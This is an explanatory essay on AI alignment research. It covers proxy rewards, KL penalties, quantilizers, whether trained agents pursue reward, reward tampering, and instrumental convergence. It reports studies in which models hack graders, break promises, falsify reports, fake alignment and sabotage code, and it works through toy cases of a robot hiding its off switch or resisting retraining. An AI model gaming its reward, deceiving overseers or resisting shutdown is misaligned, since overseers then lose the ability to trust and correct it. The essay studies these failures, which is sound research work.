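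In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents make it much easier to specify goals. A language agent, in their sense, is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The model summarises what the agent observes, adds the summary to its stored beliefs, and plans from those beliefs and its stated goals. Engineers who want a robot to stack blocks, for example, could write that down instead of inventing a formula based on the height of a block. Joseph Carlsmith's estimates imply roughly a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if artificial general intelligence arrives, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower this figure about tenfold.

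Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the same idea to Stuart Russell's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to run trials on them. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was such a system, with curing cancer as its only aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, because its aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that we can't assume a superintelligent system would understand instructions so crudely that designers would have to write every value into a formula.

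GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it knows what people value, but weaker evidence about what a model would do after training on a flawed reward. GPT-4o was describing what it would do in an imaginary situation, and the second question made the right answer obvious.

An agent can know human values without being rewarded for acting on them. If the parcel robot maximises a proxy with no penalty for breakages, it takes the shortcut even if it contains a language model that can explain why the owner would be upset about the vase. The theorem counts only the information in the proxy, so it excludes the robot's knowledge of its owner's feelings, which is part of its model of the world.

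Designers can put that knowledge into the objective, for instance by having a language model judge how well each outcome fulfils a written goal. They would then need to write only a few sentences, and the proxy could still contain a great deal of information about the true reward. This answers much of the worry about how much information designers would have to supply. But the model's judgement would have to be reliable even for strange outcomes that a strong optimiser might find, like the answers that triggered a glitch in the faulty grader. And a language agent with a harmless stated goal is safe only if the underlying model tries to achieve that goal, which depends on what it learned in training.

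Designers would also have to decide whose values count. Gabriel points out that people can be wrong about what they ought to do, so a system can't become ethical just by learning from their choices. Someone has to decide, for example, whether its data should include the behaviour of clearly unethical people.

### Staying close to a base policy

The theorems concern an agent that maximises its proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also studied an agent that optimises less hard. It chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

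λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is a base distribution, which in their theorem is spread evenly over the best uninformed policies. The number λ sets how hard the agent optimises, and corresponds to 1/β in the training of language models. The best distribution is

P(π) = P₀(π) · exp(λ · f(π)) / Z

where f(π) is the expected proxy reward of policy π, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

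Suppose the grid's coding agent has three policies. Leaving the code alone has a true value and a proxy value of 0. Fixing a fault has a true value and a proxy value of 1. Rewriting the simulator has a true value of −100 but a proxy value of 5. The base distribution gives rewriting the simulator a probability of one in a million and the other two policies almost equal probabilities.

| λ | Chance of fixing the fault | Chance of rewriting the simulator | Expected true value |
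|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.008% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 73% | 24% | −23 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% | −99.9 |

A little optimisation helps, mostly by making the agent fix the fault more often, but more is disastrous because the exponential weighting shifts probability towards the policy with the highest proxy value, however rare that policy was initially.

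Marklund and colleagues call the general result Goldilocks' law. If the base policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero let the agent beat the contemporary value. They construct the proxy by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise, so that it carries as little information as we like. At λ = 0 the agent follows the base distribution. As λ starts to rise, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to the scaling factor times the average variance in true value among the base policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation increases the expected true value.

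The law doesn't identify the right λ, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny. In the example, the true value peaks at about 0.76 when λ is near 1.4, but we needed the true values to find this. The method also gives up much of what makes powerful AI attractive, because an agent that stays close to familiar policies is unlikely to cure a disease in a way nobody has thought of.

In experiments with language models, a KL penalty can reduce reward hacking, but it can also limit the gains from training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary reward model, training with a KL penalty gave much better policies than training without one. With a reward model fine-tuned not to overrate unfamiliar responses, the penalty made the results worse. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a coding-style grader exploit reached a rate of 49.8% in one setting without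 a penalty. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but it left accuracy within 3 points of the model before reinforcement learning, so most of the benefit of training was lost. The paper's own method suppressed the hacking while keeping the gain in accuracy. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some recent developers omit the KL penalty.

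The penalty is also only as good as the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that it keeps language models close to an imitation of people rather than to people themselves. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator was trained on too little data to rule it out and assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that takes the action one time in a thousand then incurs no penalty for doing so, although its divergence from real people is infinite.

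Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem can persist however much data the imitator has. They consider an ideal imitator that considers every program that might explain human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like a person until some new kind of event happens, and maximises reward from then on. If this program is 100 bits longer than one that simply behaves like a person, it gets at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Past behaviour can't lower this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. An agent that starts maximising reward after the event therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 100 bits over its life. Simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, so the agent will be able to make this switch unless the limit on its lifetime penalty is small.

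The ideal imitator cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. When they fine-tuned the language model Mixtral-8x7B, they found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that reinforcement learning exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory but is also intractable without approximation.

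*Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises the agent for differing from the base policy in how often it visits each state, rather than in which actions it takes. Small differences in action can add up, as when a robot that steers one degree further left at every step ends up in a different room. In the paper's experiments, this penalty prevented reward hacking while the true reward still rose, whereas unrestrained training on the proxy did worse than the base policy. The designer still needs a base policy that visits acceptable states.

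### Quantilizers

Under a KL penalty, a high enough proxy reward can make a rare policy almost certain. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which puts a fixed limit on how much more likely any action can become. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

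If q is 0.1, the quantilizer chooses from the best tenth of the distribution, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as before. In general,

Q(a) ≤ P₀(a) / q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a and P₀(a) is the base probability. Multiplying both sides by any hidden cost that is never negative, and adding up over all the actions, shows that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility.

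One answer in 10,000 was worthless but got the faulty grader's highest mark, so a system that submitted the best-scoring of 100,000 answers almost always submitted a worthless one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 submits a worthless answer 1% of the time, and generating more answers doesn't raise this rate. With q = 0.1, the grid's coding agent would have a one in 100,000 chance of rewriting the simulator. The agent's expected true value would be about 0.999, well above the best that the KL penalty achieved in that example.

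This guarantee is useful only if disasters are rare enough under the base distribution. If people's ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in 50, a limit of a hundred times that rate is no protection. The gain is also modest, since choosing from the top 1% amounts to log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, of selection. A system that works by sampling has to generate about a hundred candidates for each choice, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this probably can't compete with training a larger model for longer.

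Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of 0.1. The person would then complete the sequence with a probability of one in ten billion, but a quantilizer that makes each choice separately with q = 0.1 could take all ten actions with certainty. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then gets only one selection for the entire plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming that harms arise independently, and provides a polynomial-time algorithm.

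Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee applies. He splits the true reward into the proxy and a remainder that the designer left out. Quantilization gives the best guarantee when this remainder can't be very positive, which means the proxy's main fault is that it misses costs. If the remainder can't be very negative, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. If the remainder is unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

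Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using neural networks that imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, the quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than an agent trained to maximise the proxy. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in a driving task and in video pinball. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. There were only 380 pinball demonstrations, so the top 1% amounted to about four games, which may be too few to learn from.

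Quantilization resembles satisficing, in which an agent accepts any sufficiently good result, but MIRI notes that it has one advantage. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job for it, since that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if building a maximiser is very rare in its base distribution.

### Learning preferences during use

All these methods keep the proxy fixed and restrain the agent. The alternative is to improve the proxy while the agent works. Marklund and colleagues list three ways to do this. The designer can give feedback on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can learn from its environment what the designer wants.

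In the simple case of a million groups, the designer needed 4 million bits only because the proxy had to cover every group before anyone knew which one was attainable. If the agent first finds out which group is attainable and then asks about it, the minimum falls to about 4 bits. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent can only ask whether a particular outcome is safe, it will still need about a thousand questions on average to find a safe one, but that is far easier than planning for a million groups in advance.

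The designer can no longer specify the objective once and leave the agent alone. Someone has to keep answering questions and judge outcomes before they happen, using only descriptions, which is hard when a plan is too complicated for a person to follow. Feedback after an action comes too late if the damage is permanent, as with a blackout that destroys equipment.

The agent also needs a reason to seek corrections and accept them. If it maximises its current proxy, it may do better by avoiding questions whose answers would change that proxy, or by influencing the answers. An agent that is uncertain about the true reward and treats the designer's answers as evidence has a reason to ask, which is the idea behind the off-switch game. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

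## Whether agents trained by reward come to pursue reward

The agent discussed so far maximises whatever reward function it is given. Real training works less directly, by making rewarded behaviour more likely. The same behaviour can serve several different goals, so a trained agent might pursue the reward signal, the outcome the reward was meant to track, or something else that happened to coincide with reward during training.

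### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that earned its reward in a video game by collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as a case of the right behaviour for the wrong reason.

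Imagine three agents that play this game perfectly. One pursues the coin, another pursues the right-hand end of the level, and another pursues reward.

| Situation | Coin-seeker | Right-runner | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right, as in training | goes right | goes right | goes right |
| Coin at the left | goes left | goes right | goes left |
| Coin at the left, but the agent knows that the grader now pays for reaching the right | goes left | goes right | goes right |
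| Coin at the right, and a button at the start that pays more than the coin | goes right | goes right | presses the button |

All three earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards don't favour one over another. Which one the learning algorithm produces depends on other things, such as what is easiest for the network to learn. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one elsewhere. The right-runner is still good at jumping over obstacles when the coin moves, but it uses this skill to get to the wrong place.

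The designer can rule out the right-runner by putting the coin in different places during training, but this does not separate the coin-seeker from the reward-seeker, since collecting the coin still brings the reward wherever the coin is. A level that separates them has to reward something other than the coin, and the reward-seeker does better there. Suppose that in one level in a hundred the grader mistakenly rewards touching a wall instead of collecting the coin, and the agent can tell which level it is. The coin-seeker then averages 0.99 per level and the reward-seeker averages 1. Højmark and colleagues give this as a reason why reward-seeking may be hard to remove, because more varied training penalises most wrong goals but not the goal of getting reward.

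### Turner's argument

Many writers on AI risk used to assume that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would pursue its reward signal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this does not follow from how training works. His essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly. The simplest of these changes the policy's parameters θ after the agent takes action a in state s and receives return G:

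θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more probable, and η is the learning rate. Suppose the parcel robot takes the shortcut with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot takes the shortcut and earns 8. The last term equals 0.5, so with η at 0.1 the new θ is 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability rises to 60%. For this to happen, nothing inside the robot has to represent the number 8 or the fact that it was a reward.

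Turner concludes that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. If the robot later learns about the button, it could press it, but its past training has not made it choose actions because they lead to button presses. If it already aims to keep the room tidy, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead to less tidying in future.

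One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should select agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce people whose main goal is to spread them. Similarly, selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in a game is the only red object, for example, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward.

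He accepts that reward can become a goal. If an agent already acts because it expects reward, and this earns it reward, training will strengthen that motive too. He expected such motives to be secondary in most agents, since an agent would usually learn to pursue concrete things before it learned about reward.

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano objected that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world gets more reward by choosing what it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, unless reward and task completion coincide perfectly. Training should therefore move it towards pursuing reward. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent may come to pursue task completion while the two still coincide in its experience. If it understands its situation, it may then avoid experiences that would change its goal. Other features of the training method could also outweigh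 a slight difference in reward.

In the coin game, the reward-seeker's advantage was only 1%, and Byrnes could be right that something else outweighs it. The advantage grows as the grader makes more mistakes and as the agent gets better at spotting them. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest for capable models trained on unreliable graders.

### What convergence theorems assume

Some learning algorithms provably find an optimal policy. Q-learning, for example, converges on the correct value of every action in a finite Markov decision process if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed (the rates must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number). If the house contains a button that pays a reward of 100, a robot that meets these conditions will eventually learn to press it, whatever it did before.

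Turner accepts the theorems but denies that their conditions hold for agents in the real world. He points out that a person who learned by an algorithm with such a guarantee could be forced into drug addiction, since they would travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. People avoid this partly by never trying the drug. A robot that tried every action in every state would soon destroy itself. A language model can't try every response either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of twenty items each.

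Defenders of the reward-maximising picture can reply that reinforcement learning would be useless if agents did not end up roughly where the reward is, and that the theorems explain why they do. They can add that a neural network generalises, so it may assign a high value to pressing a button it has never pressed. These points support the claim that training usually raises reward in familiar situations, but they don't establish what the agent pursues. All three agents in the coin game follow an optimal policy as long as the coin stays at the right, so even perfect convergence during training is compatible with any of the three goals.

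Turner's argument is also weaker for agents that plan. A designer can build an agent that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the most, which makes reward its goal by construction. Turner agrees that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such an agent, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that training real systems leads to anything like AIXI.

### Reward tampering

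If an agent does pursue its reward signal, the easiest way for it to get more reward may be to interfere with the process that produces the signal. This is called reward tampering. It is also called wireheading, a name that comes from experiments in which rats received direct electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) divides the opportunities by what the agent changes. The agent can change the reward signal, like a hypothetical system administrator that finds the variable in the computer's memory that holds its reward, raises it, and encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower it. It can change the reward function, for example by writing its own software update. Or it can change its observations, like a surveillance system that is rewarded for low crime and blacks out its cameras.

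Planning agents can avoid some of this if they evaluate the future differently. Everitt and Hutter compare two objectives:

maximise the signals: r₁γ + r₂γ² + r₃γ³ + …

maximise by the current function: R(h₁)γ + R(h₂)γ² + R(h₃)γ³ + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories of actions and observations that the agent predicts, and R is its current reward function. Suppose the parcel robot can spend one step rewriting its reward function so that every later step gives a reward of 100. With γ at 0.9, the later signals are together worth hundreds of times as much as a delivery. A robot that maximises the signals therefore rewrites the function, while one that judges by its current function gives the rewrite a value of 0 because it predicts that no deliveries would follow.

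The robot that uses its current reward function can still tamper with its observations. If the function rewards a camera image of a delivered parcel, the robot can score as well by holding a photograph in front of the camera as by delivering a parcel. The method also needs an agent with an explicit model that separates predicting the future from evaluating it, which many reinforcement learners lack.

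### Reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter had earlier proposed that an agent should treat reward as information about what to pursue. The agent assumes that there is a true utility function over states of the world, but doesn't know what it is. It uses each reward as evidence about that function and tries to bring about states with high utility.

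This is not enough by itself, because the agent can choose its evidence. In one example, a chess program can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns a two-thirds probability to losing having a utility of −1 and a one-third probability to losing having a utility of 1. The neutral position has a utility of 0 in both cases. The program could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Taking that reward at face value, it would conclude that losing has a utility of 1, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

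Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. In any state an action might lead to, the rewards the agent expects to see must have the same probabilities as the rewards its beliefs about utility predict. Those beliefs predict a reward of 1 for losing only a third of the time, but the fixed sensor would report it every time, so the program may not fix the sensor. Losing honestly is worth

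⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓

which is less than 0, so the program prefers the neutral position. They prove that, under this restriction, the value of every permitted action depends only on the states it leads to and on the agent's current beliefs about utility. The agent gains nothing by altering the signal. It can still learn from the rewards it actually receives, just as deciding to open the fridge tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing milk does.

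In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent was mostly left with only states in which the sensor reported accurately. But the proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it requires the agent's beliefs about rewards and about utility to match whenever its sensors are working. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this match in a realistic system. The proof also rules out only an incentive to tamper, so the agent could still tamper by accident.

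### Why an advanced agent might decide that reward is the goal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that when an agent learns its goal from rewards, accurate reward data cannot resolve an ambiguity about what that goal is. Suppose a box displays a number for how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. The agent can suppose that its goal is a high number on the box or a high reading from the camera, and both hypotheses fit everything it has seen.

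The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal is the goal.
- Testing the hypotheses costs little.
- The agent has enough possible actions that some way of interfering with the signal probably exists.
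- It can probably outwit less capable agents, including people, who try to stop it.

The agent could test whether the signal is what counts by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step, and the card would earn 1 if this hypothesis is true. The agent gives the hypothesis only a 2% chance, but expects to run for another thousand steps. If the hypothesis is true, the agent gains an extra 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the expected gain is 2, while the agent loses at most one step's reward of 0.9 by testing. The result would support the hypothesis, because the learning process does receive whatever the camera reads.

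Turner disagrees mainly with the picture of an agent that forms hypotheses about what its reward depends on and then pursues the best-supported one. The policies he has in mind don't treat reward as evidence about a goal. The assumption about bias is also doubtful, even for planners, since training on rubbish collection might give an agent a strong tendency to think in terms of rubbish. The argument is more convincing for an agent designed to infer and maximise reward, and it gives designers a reason not to build one.

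### Changing what models believe about the grader

The question became easier to test once language models could reason about their own training. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards cause its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release.

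The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that described the grader's preference as a fact. The documents never showed an AI model acting on it. The researchers did not state the preference in the prompt because models often recognise this as a test.

Changing one belief was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and another copy on documents that said the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

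gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. They did the same with two other matters of coding style and two other authorities (OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law).

They applied this method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, fine-tuning 36 copies of each. The run concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other authorities grew during training. Gaps between those other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were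 mixed on the other two.

Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed their preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
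|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded task completion did not make it less honest. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

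### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

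They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than editing tests.

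The evidence that the gap grew during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Models often failed to recall the documents in more complex settings, so a small gap may mean only that they didn't recall the relevant belief. One authority's documents may also have been more believable than another's, which could distort the gap at any one checkpoint. But this can't easily explain why the gap grew, because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

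Readers have raised other doubts. The checkpoints had no safety training, and such training might have made them give more weight to OpenAI's wishes. It is also odd for a company's leadership to have a strict policy on quotation marks. The study did not examine the models' internals to find out what had changed. Højmark and colleagues themselves doubt that the method will keep working, since more capable models may notice that someone has planted a belief.

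According to Anthropic's system cards, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. These were mostly superficial changes in style, so being aware of a grader need not make a model misbehave.

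### Does hacking show that reward is the goal?

Turner has since argued that the frequent cheating of recent language models does not count against his essay. People use "reward hacking" to mean both trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake and finding unintended solutions to a task, such as writing out the expected answers to a set of tests instead of writing a working program. Nearly all the known cases are unintended solutions. When researchers at Anthropic tried in 2024 to lead a model step by step from flattery to editing its own reward, the model edited its reward in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials.

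Turner also thinks a model's stated reasons do little to show whether it pursues reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. It might also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or as a final goal. He proposes a stricter test, in which a model trained in the ordinary way must reliably choose reward over completing the task when it can have only one, and must also try to influence the reward signal itself.

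The promise-breaking experiment doesn't meet this standard, because the model broke its promise to finish the task. Another of Højmark and colleagues' examples comes closer. A user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. It gave up the task for the expected reward, though it did not tamper with anything. Højmark and colleagues also chose this example for its clarity, and their definition deliberately covers models that pursue reward only as a means. Their results are therefore strong evidence that training can make a model care about what its grader rewards, but much weaker evidence that reward becomes its final goal.

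Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he expected agents to acquire other goals before they knew what reward was. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

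A rival explanation is that models learn to guess what a test is about and adjust their behaviour to fit, even if they have no desire for reward. Psychologists call the cues that let people do this in experiments "demand characteristics". Language models can make similar guesses because they are trained on text about reward models and safety tests. Good guesses earn reward, so training strengthens the habit. The share of test transcripts in which the model reasoned explicitly about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6% between the early and late checkpoints of the same o3 run. In a transcript that OpenAI published, a model speculates about whether its score depends on certain keywords, and refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

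The two explanations predict different behaviour when there is no sign of a test. A habit of guessing should fade, while a model with reward as its goal should keep looking for ways to get it. The experiments so far can't show which explanation is right, because they mostly use tasks that resemble tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other goals that would fit the same training, such as having each action reinforced, or being deployed whether or not this brings reward. In all these cases, if a model behaves well because it expects a grader to approve, its good behaviour in tests gives a designer poor evidence of what it will do when nobody is grading.

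### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the original exploit. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used invented documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than it was. When they asked it to work on the code for their own study, it sometimes tried to sabotage that code.

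Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on more varied situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught the model how to cheat and chosen environments where cheating was possible, so the study shows that misconduct can spread this way, but not how often it does in normal development.

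Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models learn to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task properly. That might explain why the models cheat on new tasks, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would help malicious users, since no grader had rewarded them for that. Alternatively, the models might learn to see themselves as agents that cheat, and then do other things they associate with such agents.

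A remedy called inoculation prompting supports this second explanation. During training, the developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats and earns the same rewards, but the wider misconduct largely disappears. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends on both the reward function and how the model interprets the rewarded behaviour. However, in 2026, Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that common interventions of this kind can leave the misconduct hidden, so that it reappears when a prompt contains certain cues.

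## Why agents with different goals may want the same means

Training can leave an agent with a final goal that its designers didn't intend and can't identify. The designers might still be able to predict some of its behaviour, because very different final goals can require the same means. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels and a robot whose goal is to break vases both need a charged battery.

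Steve Omohundro developed this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Chin notes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) that Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics rather than speculating about machine psychology. A rational system with almost any goal has reason to become more efficient, keep its goal from changing, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody has to program these aims into it. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine told to fetch coffee has reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

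Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in the 2012 paper that also defends the orthogonality thesis. He claims that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. His candidates include survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

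### Survival, stable goals and resources

The argument is easy to check for a reward maximiser. Suppose the parcel robot makes one delivery a day, worth a reward of 4.05, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. If it works forever, its return is 4.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.5. If its owner switches it off tonight, its return is only today's 4.05. If it can prevent this by hiding the switch, and doing so reduces its return by 1, it gets 39.5. The optimal policy therefore hides the switch, even though the reward function includes no term for survival.

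Shutdown lowers the return only if the agent expects more reward from carrying on than from stopping. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 from the robot's reward each day to account for electricity. Each day then brings −0.95, and working forever brings −9.5, so the robot does best to switch itself off at once. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, but it can when the agent is able to end the task.

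A change of goal can be as bad for the agent as shutdown. Suppose the owner plans to retrain the robot tonight to water the garden. By its current reward function, a future without deliveries is worth 0, so it would give up as much as 36.45 to prevent the retraining. But a robot that maximises the reward signal would prefer to be retrained if gardening gave a reward of 6 a day.

Extra resources can't lower the return of an optimal policy if acquiring them takes away no reward, because the agent can leave them unused. They often raise it. Faster wheels might let the robot finish the careful route in two steps instead of three, which would raise the value of a delivery from 4.05 to 4.5. The robot would give up as much as 0.45 per delivery to have the wheels. But a robot that maximises the negated reward breaks the vase on its first step and turns back, so faster wheels are no use to it. Electricity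 is useful to both robots. Whether agents with different goals want the same resource therefore depends on the resource as well as on the goals.

### From useful means to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, and that predictions of catastrophe need a third.

| Thorstad's name | Claim | What an argument for it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some means would help to achieve most final goals in most situations | Facts about which means are useful |
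| Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means | That the agents act on their goals, and that nothing else they value outweighs the benefit |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | That the benefit keeps growing up to that point, and outweighs any value they place on humanity |

Thorstad uses his own case to illustrate that an agent won't necessarily pursue whatever would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to pursue one of them in ways that conflict with the others.

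A penalty for theft deters an agent only if it exceeds what the agent stands to gain. Suppose the faster wheels belong to a neighbour, and the robot's reward function subtracts 2 for theft. For a single delivery, stealing them would gain 0.45 and lose 2, so the robot leaves them alone. If it expects to deliver parcels forever, the wheels are worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5, and it steals them. The finite penalty for breaking vases failed for the same reason.

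An agent may also seek some power without seeking enough to disempower everyone. Most people want money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad adds that this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing. A robot that delivers one parcel a day needs only one set of wheels. Controlling the roads, the power supply and anyone who could get in its way might still make delivery slightly more certain, but the robot would take control of them only if its reward function put almost no value on what other people would lose.

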